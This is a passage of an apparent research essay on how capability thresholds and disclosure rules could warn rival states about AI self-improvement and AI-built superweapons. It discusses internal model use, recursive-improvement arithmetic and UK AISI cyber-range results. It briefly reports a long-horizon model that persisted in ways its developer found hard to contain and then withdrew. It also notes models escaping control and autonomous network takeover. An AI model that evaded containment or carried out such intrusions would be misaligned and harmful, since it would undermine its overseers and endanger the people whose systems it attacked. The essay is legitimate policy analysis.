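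Apollo's predictions have a more mixed record. Stix and colleagues were right that the most capable systems would do valuable work inside the company first. They also thought it likely that a growing number would stay there, some for as long as they were used, but there is little sign of that so far. OpenAI released Astra about a month after the first evidence of its use. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle for business customers, and a company that keeps its best model private loses sales to the other. The only model in the table that OpenAI has said it will not release is GPT-6.1 Astra, and it gave safety as the reason. Companies might behave differently if private use became much more valuable than sales, which is the situation Apollo had in mind, but the 2026 cases are too early to test that.

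The documented cases are weak evidence that using models internally before release shifts power between states. Most of the work is pure mathematics, and the one clear example of AI research involved a small model in a public contest. Sarma and colleagues note that developers do not systematically report how much computing power goes to experiments run by AI, or how much of a new model's improvement came from an AI's ideas.

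### What the public and a developer's government can learn

The public learns what a developer decides to publish, usually at release. OpenAI's system cards now have sections on internal deployment, an improvement on 2025. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the rollout began, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, also the day of release. Apollo had asked for a system card before internal use.

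In the November card, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the part of its framework that deals with automated AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the company credit for admitting this. The statement covers only released models, so an unreleased one could have met the threshold earlier. The fluid-equations model might have, since OpenAI rated it well above Astra in September, but skill in mathematics does not prove skill in AI research.

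A developer's own government can learn somewhat more, at least on paper. In July 2026 Transformer compared the internal-use provisions of three state laws. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have nearly identical provisions. Developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Before they release a model or "use it extensively internally", they must also review whether their safeguards are adequate. Neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards.

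SB 53, the only one of the three in effect at the time, also requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI science adviser reviews them. An earlier draft of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed this and legislators dropped the provision. If a report is alarming, the office can alert the attorney general or the governor, but according to Transformer none of them can compel the company to act.

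New York's law takes effect in 2027 and lets the state's Department of Financial Services issue regulations, which could in theory specify what developers have to report. Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate.

Quarterly reporting is slow compared with the cases above. The fluid-equations model reached its best-known result eight days after training began. Astra's known period of internal use before release lasted 33 days, so all of it could have fallen between two reports. Incident reporting does not make up for this. According to one commentator quoted in Transformer, even the July break-in at another company, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, does not seem to qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

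European law gives regulators earlier notice but much less detail. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will reach the computing threshold for "systemic risk", which can be before training ends. From this notice, the Commission learns that a large model is coming, but not what it can do. A fuller safety report is due later, before the company puts the model on the market, under the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count some internal uses as "placing on the market", such as those essential to a service for other people. It is less clear whether this covers a model that only helps its developer's own researchers.

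Lawyers might be able to argue that other laws cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some explicitly include internal use in the definition. But an interpretation that a regulator could argue for is much weaker than a reporting duty that companies already accept.

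### What a rival state can learn

None of these rules gives a rival state more information than the public gets. California's reports are confidential, and the European notice goes to the Commission. Without spying, a rival can only read a company's published safety framework and wait for the system card.

Confidential reporting may even make a rival more suspicious. If China's government knows that American companies file reports on internal use that it cannot see, it may assume the reports contain something worth hiding. American officials could offer reassurance, but China would have to trust their description of documents it cannot read. Reports that only one government can read help it manage risk at home, but they do not by themselves create a trigger that both sides can observe.

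The reports also miss part of what a rival fears, because American state disclosure laws are mostly about catastrophic harm, such as an accident or a model that escapes control. A rival also has to worry about a model that works as intended and gives the United States a large lead in weapons research. Such a model might look reassuring in a safety report because it does what its users ask and stays within its limits. Hendrycks's argument for deterrence covers both dangers.

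Rumour fills some of the gap, but not very reliably. OpenAI launched its effort on the fluid equations after hearing that somebody had solved two of the famous problems it later attempted, and it believed the fluid equations were one of them. When it contacted the people involved, an Anthropic employee and a university mathematician, it learned that they had solved a related but different problem. If a competitor in the same industry could get this wrong, a foreign government relying on gossip could make a much more serious mistake.

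### Testing before internal use begins

A threshold that a developer applies only at release comes too late to warn of internal use. By then the developer may have been using the model for a month or more, and a rival that waits for the announcement will learn about a system the developer has already begun to replace. The developer can avoid this problem by applying the threshold before internal use, which is when METR and Apollo both want testing.

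The earlier condition for lateness, *D* + *R* > *T*, shows how much difference this makes, because *D*, the rival's wait for the result, counts from first use. If the developer reports the result and then waits for a period *w* before using the model, *D* becomes −*w*, and the threshold is too late only if

*R* − *w* > *T*.

Suppose, as before, that the rival's response time *R* and the time *T* before the shift in power becomes irreversible are both six months. When the response began three months after first use, it finished three months too late. If the developer instead reported the result and waited one month before first use, the response would finish a month early.

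It is hard to say when internal use begins. The fluid-equations model was doing research four days after its training started, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version while they were still working on the problem. A single test on 28 August would have measured a model that had barely begun training. A threshold would have to apply to each substantially improved checkpoint, with a new test and any required waiting period each time.

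Testing is also hard to separate from use. OpenAI described both the May proof and the work on the fluid equations as evaluations, and each produced a new result. A developer could do a lot of valuable research and call all of it testing. A workable rule would probably have to define internal use by scale, such as the number of copies running or the computing power used, so that it exempted small tests but covered 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

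Tests before internal use will also miss things. OpenAI writes that its existing evaluations had not captured the long-horizon model's behaviour and that it found the problems only through limited use. This is a smaller problem for a capability threshold, which measures what a model can do, because most of the failures concerned what the model chose to do. But the two overlap, since the model's persistence made it both more useful and harder to contain. OpenAI had also built its tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and detecting abilities that appear only after days of work would need tests that last for days.

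A developer that waits before using a new model internally also loses research progress, while a competitor that doesn't wait gets ahead. OpenAI accepted that loss when it withdrew the long-horizon model, but only after an incident, and it restored access within weeks. A company acting alone would find it much harder to keep waiting before every new model without an incident to justify the delay.

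## Why a continuing improvement process can matter more than a fixed model

The faster a developer's models would otherwise improve, the more it loses by waiting. In a month, it loses little at an ordinary pace, but far more if AI systems are doing the research ten times faster. The third step of the argument about thresholds, that continued improvement shifts power more than any fixed model, also depends on this rate of improvement.

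As the earlier example of two companies with equally able models showed, a capability threshold measures the level a developer has reached, not how fast its models are improving. A simple model shows how much that difference matters.

### How a lead grows or runs out

Suppose that developer A leads developer B by *L* months of progress, meaning that B would need *L* months at its present pace to match what A has today. Call B's pace 1 and assume that it never changes. If A stops at a fixed model, B draws level after *L* months. If A keeps improving at speed *s*, so that it makes *s* months' worth of B's progress every month, its lead after *t* months is

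*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*.

Four months is a reasonable value for *L*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. The gap between countries may differ, though critics of MAIM whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer also put the United States and China only months apart. The table follows three possible courses for a year from the day A's model crosses some capability threshold.

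| What A does next | Speed *s* | Test result on the first day | A's lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at a fixed model | 0 | Threshold crossed | None (B is 8 months ahead) |
| Improves at twice B's pace | 2 | Threshold crossed | 16 months |
| Improves at ten times B's pace | 10 | Threshold crossed | 112 months |

The test gives the same result in all three rows because it measures A's current capability, and the rows differ only in what A does afterwards. A rival that saw the result would not know whether A's lead would vanish by the summer or grow to nine years.

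A second, higher threshold would help somewhat. If it were 12 months of progress above the first, A would cross it after six months at speed 2 and after about five weeks at speed 10. Observers could calculate A's pace from the time between crossings, but only after the second one. At speed 10, A's lead would by then have grown from 4 months to almost 15.

### Ten thousand copies of a researcher

The speed of 10 comes from the original case for MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which work around the clock. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

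Ten thousand copies working at 100 times human pace do the work of a million people, so progress could speed up tenfold even if much of that labour were wasted. If the company employed 2,000 human researchers (an invented figure), the copies would multiply its research labour by 500. A tenfold speed-up would then mean that each doubling of labour sped up progress by about 29%. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tenfold figure for illustration and did not derive it.

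The illustration assumes that the AI is as good as the best people at choosing what to work on, not just at carrying out experiments. It also assumes that the copies can find enough different things to do, that the developer has enough chips to run both the copies and their experiments, and that nothing slow, such as a long training run or a human decision, holds up the whole team.

Running enough copies looks like the easiest condition to meet. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing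 power than today's models and that OpenAI would leave no chips for its customers.

The quality of the automated researchers is more doubtful. Chan and colleagues, including scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A million automated workers that all get stuck on the same problems would get less done than a million people.

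Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a recursion could outpace rivals even if its improvements were not explosive. The lead formula supports this, since *s* is constant in every row of the table and even a speed of 2 quadruples A's lead in a year.

### When better models speed up the next round

If better models do better research, though, *s* will not stay constant. Each improvement gives the developer more research capacity, but the next improvement is usually harder to find, and *s* rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

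Let *S* be the quality of A's software, defined so that doubling it lets A run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let *H* be all the research A has done so far. Suppose that

*S* is proportional to *H*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *r* is the return to research. To double *S*, A must multiply *H* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so every doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

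2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows.

Recursive improvement can still threaten rivals when the return is below 1. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone now halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. Suppose that B keeps up that pace and that automation makes A's first doubling in efficiency ten times faster, cutting it to 0.45 months. With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next three take 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6 months. In just under seven months, A makes as much progress as B would in 18, and a four-month lead grows to about 15 months. The fifth doubling would take 7.2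 months, longer than B's 4.5, so the lead would stop growing unless A added chips or staff.

If the return *r* is above 1, the formula eventually gives the absurd result of infinite software quality. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces this to the assumption that every improvement feeds back into research at once. A real cycle takes time, which he calls the generation time, and he shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

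Ord thinks this very unlikely. A developer might redesign a model's scaffold in seconds, but pretraining (a model's main training run) takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over the research, hold at a fast, steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. Long training runs now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main run. They can also use a model before its training ends, as OpenAI did when it put one to work on the fluid equations four days after training began.

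A ceiling on software progress limits the lead that the formula predicts. Suppose the best software that A's chips could run lies 60 months of progress above A's starting point. At speed 10, recursive improvement would get A there in six months with a lead of 58 months, and B would then gain a month on A every month. Whether this lead matters depends on what A could do with it, but it is temporary unless A uses it to prevent B from catching up.

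### What researchers estimate the return to be

The best current estimates put *r* above 1, with wide margins of error. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past software progress with growth in the number of researchers in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. By the formula above, each doubling would then take between 89% and 72% as long as the last.

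The 90% intervals around these estimates are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a return below 1. At a return of 0.4, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, a rough measure that could miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed.

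Averaging the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else slowed it. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Over those 17 months, A would have made the equivalent of about 40 months of progress at today's pace, so a four-month lead over a rival that stayed at today's pace would have grown to about 27 months.

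The calculation uses a separate, questionable exponent for how the speed of discovery responds to the number of researchers working at the same time. Estimates of that exponent average 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make discovery 2.6 times faster, although people who work in parallel tend to duplicate one another's efforts. Ord takes 1 as the upper limit. The simple formula above uses exactly 1, and with the same ratio *r* of about 1.4 it still gives a tenfold pace, but after roughly 23 months, half a year later.

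Chan and colleagues list other reasons why *r* could be lower or higher. The estimates come from years when the number of chips was growing quickly, so they may count gains made possible by more computing power as software progress. That would make the estimated *r* too high for a recursion on a fixed stock of chips. But *r* could be higher because most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and because a more capable researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

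A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) was similarly cautious. It reviewed estimates for software research in general and found that the returns may be high enough for runaway growth, though the evidence was not conclusive. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed AI researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the relevant work, but they also have more reason to believe in it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate the coding agents of 2026.

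### Whether limited chips would block the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, many of them might spend their time waiting for results.

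How much the need for experimental computing would limit a software-driven explosion depends on the size of the experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that such an explosion is not possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, at least on the limited data available. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the computing needed for training runs and experiments by the same factor. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the obstacle mostly disappears. They already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure directly how far companies can substitute researchers for experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

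There is some evidence that better algorithms need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the gap comes from the algorithms themselves, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon have ideas it could not use. The gap may instead exist because researchers expected more chips every year and so had little reason to look for improvements that work on small runs. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips might look for different improvements.

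Besides chips, the parts of training that AI cannot improve could also limit progress. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute use would only halve the total, and progress would stall after efficiency had doubled once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be unevenly useful in this way and therefore expect "growth spurts". A rival that detected a spurt would have difficulty telling it from the start of much larger growth.

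An AI company can also spend the revenue from its models on more chips to build better ones, which creates a slower feedback loop through the economy. This loop favours companies that sell their best models over those that keep them secret. Power supplies and local opposition limit its speed. In the United States, data-centre developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

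### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In September 2026, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR examined whether the feedback loop was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it appeared to be strengthening.

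Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind it both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of better algorithms on capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and find that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.
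- The effect of capabilities on research, meaning how much more research the company gets done for each extra point on the index.

Nobody has measured how much each extra point raises research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate the minimum needed for the loop to sustain itself. They get about 15% per point, which is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. At that rate, 6.5 extra points would raise research effort by about the same factor as the algorithmic improvement that produced them.

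Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be about elevenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on chips, so a gain for engineers translates into a smaller gain for research as a whole.

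The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, including one of tenfold a year when all stages of development count. If that figure replaced the threefold one and everything else stayed the same, the required gain would fall to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be past the threshold. Most of their inputs also come from data that ended around 2024. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing power that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which would change several of the numbers. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but its result is not reliable to within a factor of two.

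Even taken at face value, the result does not mean that AI is failing to speed up research. In a steady state, a loop of strength *g* raises the pace that outside inputs could sustain by a factor of 1/(1 − *g*). The loop's strength at 9% a point is about 0.56, which would make progress more than twice as fast as it would have been without feedback. This is an extension of their formula and would take time to build up, but it is close to the row of the table where A improves at twice B's pace. A developer could therefore gain a year on a static rival from feedback that falls well short of an explosion. (Anthropic's own measurements of its speed-up are a separate source of evidence.)

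### Whether rivals can keep up

The weakest assumption in the calculations so far is that B's pace stays fixed, since B can automate research too. If both developers speed up, the lead after *t* months is *L* plus *t* times the difference between their speeds. If both start moving at speed 10 on the same day, for example, the lead stays at *L*.

A rival that starts later is in a worse position. Suppose B takes four months to reach the level at which A automated its research, then automates its own and also progresses at ten times the ordinary speed. By then A is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead, and it keeps that lead. In calendar time, B is still only four months behind. Both measures are correct, and people disagree about whether a few months' lead matters partly because they use different ones. Ord likewise warns that self-improvement widens the capability gap between a leading system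 and a rival a few months behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a nation with a recursion could scale up research enough to leap ahead to superintelligence, in response to critics who doubt that a lead of months could become decisive. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic is one of the companies in the race, so his view is better evidence of what companies are trying to do than of whether it would work.

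Theft is the most direct way for B to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax" and that well-resourced nations can access the companies' information. They make this point to show that sabotage is feasible, but it also undermines the prediction of an insurmountable lead, because a state that can copy its rival's weights whenever it likes is never far behind.

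A stolen model loses its value quickly unless the thief has an improvement process of its own. If B copies A's weights, A's lead falls to zero that day. But if A continues at speed 10 and B returns to its old pace, A leads by nine months again a month later. To keep up, B would have to use the stolen model as a researcher, which would take about as many chips as A uses. With far fewer chips, B would still improve more slowly than A.

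B can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which requires access to that other model. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, several researchers expected companies to keep their best systems internal partly to prevent this, and preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 of the 25. The four-month lag of open models was measured while companies were selling access to most of their strongest models, so it may understate how far rivals would fall behind a developer that stopped selling access. Ideas are harder to contain than weights, because staff change jobs and a single mistaken post can reveal an idea to competitors, as happened with OpenAI's training trick in the language-model contest.

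### From months of progress to power

Measuring a lead in months of progress also assumes that AI ability is a single quantity, which it may not be. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. A developer could become extremely good at making AI training more efficient while its models improved much more slowly at tasks whose answers nobody can quickly check. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

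Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can verify the result. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, it is not clear that current methods would produce a system that succeeds at tasks without such a check. A 112-month lead in software efficiency might therefore amount to a much smaller lead in military planning or intelligence analysis.

Turning knowledge into a working capability can also be slow. Chan and colleagues note that even a generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains, and regulation can add delay. Rivals that learned of a new design, such as the missile-defence system mentioned earlier, could respond while it was still being developed.

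The delay is shortest in cyber operations, where a model's output can itself be the weapon. Chan and colleagues' example of a domain where a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one is cyberspace. They also point out that gains in areas where defence has the advantage could make relations between states more stable.

A general lead could still matter despite the delays if, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the speed of new breakthroughs counts for more than any one weapon. A could pursue many weapons at once, and B could not prepare for each of them in turn. Not every project would have to succeed quickly, as long as A stayed far enough ahead, for long enough, to finish a few that B could not counter. A continuing improvement process would help A keep that lead better than a fixed model would, unless one model could already supply a decisive weapon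 by itself.

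## When a fixed model could change the balance of power

A fixed model can still produce new things. Human brains have changed very little since 1945, yet people have since invented the hydrogen bomb, the spy satellite and the computer worm. A state with a capable enough model could likewise stop training it, make thousands of copies, give them data and software tools, and set them to work on weapons. The copies could build on one another's results, and if one of those results were a decisive weapon, the balance of power would shift without any further improvement in the model.

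The possibility that a fixed model could change the balance of power is a serious objection to the third step of the argument about thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which would be true even if the superintelligence never improved again. A fixed model short of superintelligence could also upset the balance of power, but how far short depends on the weapon.

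### Two tiers of superweapon

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superweapon" for a breakthrough that would give one state a decisive advantage, and they distinguish two tiers. A weapon that gives "subnuclear dominance" lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A weapon that gives a "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance. For example, a "transparent ocean" would let a state locate its rivals' nuclear submarines and so threaten the forces they rely on to strike back.

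They do not discuss which of these weapons would need a model that keeps improving. One way to judge is by how much work would remain after the model's contribution.

| Weapon | Tier | What a fixed model might supply | What the state would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon against infrastructure | Subnuclear dominance | The attack itself | Access to many defended networks |
| Next-generation drones | Subnuclear dominance | Designs and control software | Factories, parts and operators |
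| Search for mobile missile launchers | Strategic monopoly | Analysis of images and signals | Constant surveillance, and weapons that arrive in time |
| Transparent ocean | Strategic monopoly | Better processing of sensor data | Sensors across the oceans |
| Missile defence | Strategic monopoly | Interceptor designs | Factories, tests and launch sites |

The search for launchers is the most worrying entry in the upper tier, because much of the work is analysis and a state may already own the satellites. But a strategic monopoly requires finding nearly every launcher. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the model has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive to retaliate. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of finding them all is 37%.

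### Network attacks as the test case

Cyberattack is the best test of the objection, because it needs no factory and because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models can do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

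In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before. Both checkpoints had the same name, so an observer who counted product releases would have missed the change.

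A larger budget can also improve a fixed model's results. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Repeated attempts help too. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. This works in a simulation where failure has no consequences, but against a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the next one.

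In The Last Ones, models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A harder test in December

AISI had a partial answer by 1 December, when its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

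Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Continued improvement saved time and money, but the older fixed model could already do the task.

The range was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to intrusions, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services most organisations use.

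Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, points to the same gap. It found that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra's average success on the evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at evasion, and evasion would matter most against a state with a competent security team.

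Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

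### From one network to a country

A weapon that gave a state subnuclear dominance would have to disable thousands of different networks at about the same time. Computing power would not be the obstacle. Attacking 10,000 networks would take about 730 billion tokens if each took as much work as Zero Energy. Those tokens would cost about $1.7 million at the median price, and they are roughly 7% of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips can generate in a day.

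The other requirements are harder to meet. The attacker must get into each network, stay hidden until it has prepared all of them, and then do lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way to do such damage, which is to switch digital thermostats on and off together until the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. AISI's ranges do not test such an attack on a national scale. The 2026 results make it plausible that a fixed model could do much of the hacking in such a campaign, but not that it could win a conflict between major powers.

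### Whether rivals would catch up

The usual reply to the fixed-model objection is that a lead would not last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. That estimate describes general ability, so the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that AISI's work suggests a lag of four to six months in cyber ability, and that open models comparable to Astra will probably arrive during 2027.

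If the lag is measured from public release, both figures understate how long a developer could have the ability to itself. OpenAI was using Astra at least 33 days before its release, which would extend a lag of four to six months to between five and seven. The estimates also concern models that anyone can download. A rival government might have better private models, or might lack the chips to run an equal model on the same scale.

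In cyber operations, a rival's ability to catch up within five months does little to prevent an attack that takes a day. The threat of retaliation protects the rival better. Subnuclear dominance by definition leaves the rival's nuclear weapons in place, so a state that destroyed its power grid would take an enormous risk, even with no equal in cyberspace. A state with such a lead seems more likely to use it for several months of unrivalled espionage.

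For hardware, the lag matters in a different way. Let *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> be the times that A and B need to turn an equally capable model into a working weapon. If B gets its model *L* months after A, A has the weapon to itself for

*L* + *W*<sub>B</sub> − *W*<sub>A</sub> months.

If both need three years and *L* is four months, A's monopoly lasts four months. It would last longer if A's factories were faster, and B could shorten it by stealing the design. So a fixed model gives A a head start that does not grow, whereas an improving model could keep increasing *L*, as in the earlier model of a lead.

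### Whether defenders could patch

Software makers can fix the flaws that an attacking model relies on, and a capable model can help them find those flaws. When OpenAI tested Astra against known flaws in a browser's code, the model also found and used two unknown ones, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. But a state planning an attack would not report what its model found, so defenders could patch those flaws only after finding them themselves or after somebody used them in an attack.

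Critical infrastructure is slow to patch even known flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these systems can go years or decades without updates, because operators cannot interrupt them or because the software's developer has gone out of business. Haigh advises patching within hours. The NCSC had already warned in a 2025 assessment that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. It expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that do not.

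Patching does nothing about weak passwords and careless configuration. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most cases where AI models reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, they got in through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The lack of an observed rise is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is weaker evidence about states, which have good reason to save their best attacks for a crisis.

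In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and partly blamed "tech on the cheap". The agency has a reason to sound urgent because its job is to persuade organisations to spend more on security, but Haigh's careful account of Zero Energy suggests it isn't simply exaggerating.

A rival couldn't counter a hardware weapon with a software patch, but it could build quieter submarines, decoys or more missiles. It would have a good chance of noticing the weapon's factories, tests or sensors in time to start building them.

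### Time to build and field a weapon

This reply is weak for cyberweapons. A state still has to choose targets and gain access, which may take months of preparation, but a fixed model could do part of that work too. AISI's results suggest that the break-in itself now takes hours or days.

The reply is strong for hardware. Even with an enormous budget, the Manhattan Project still took about three years from its start in 1942 to the first nuclear test. The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. The comparison is imperfect because the American arsenal was small for most of that time, but it shows that a country can have a revolutionary weapon first without having enough of it to dictate terms.

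Missile defence is a different kind of discouraging precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American effort to intercept incoming nuclear missiles during the Cold War, failed to produce an impermeable shield despite significant investment. An AI that was a better researcher might solve problems that defeated those engineers, but it would still have to test its interceptors against realistic targets, and flight tests, not computation, would limit how fast it could learn from failures.

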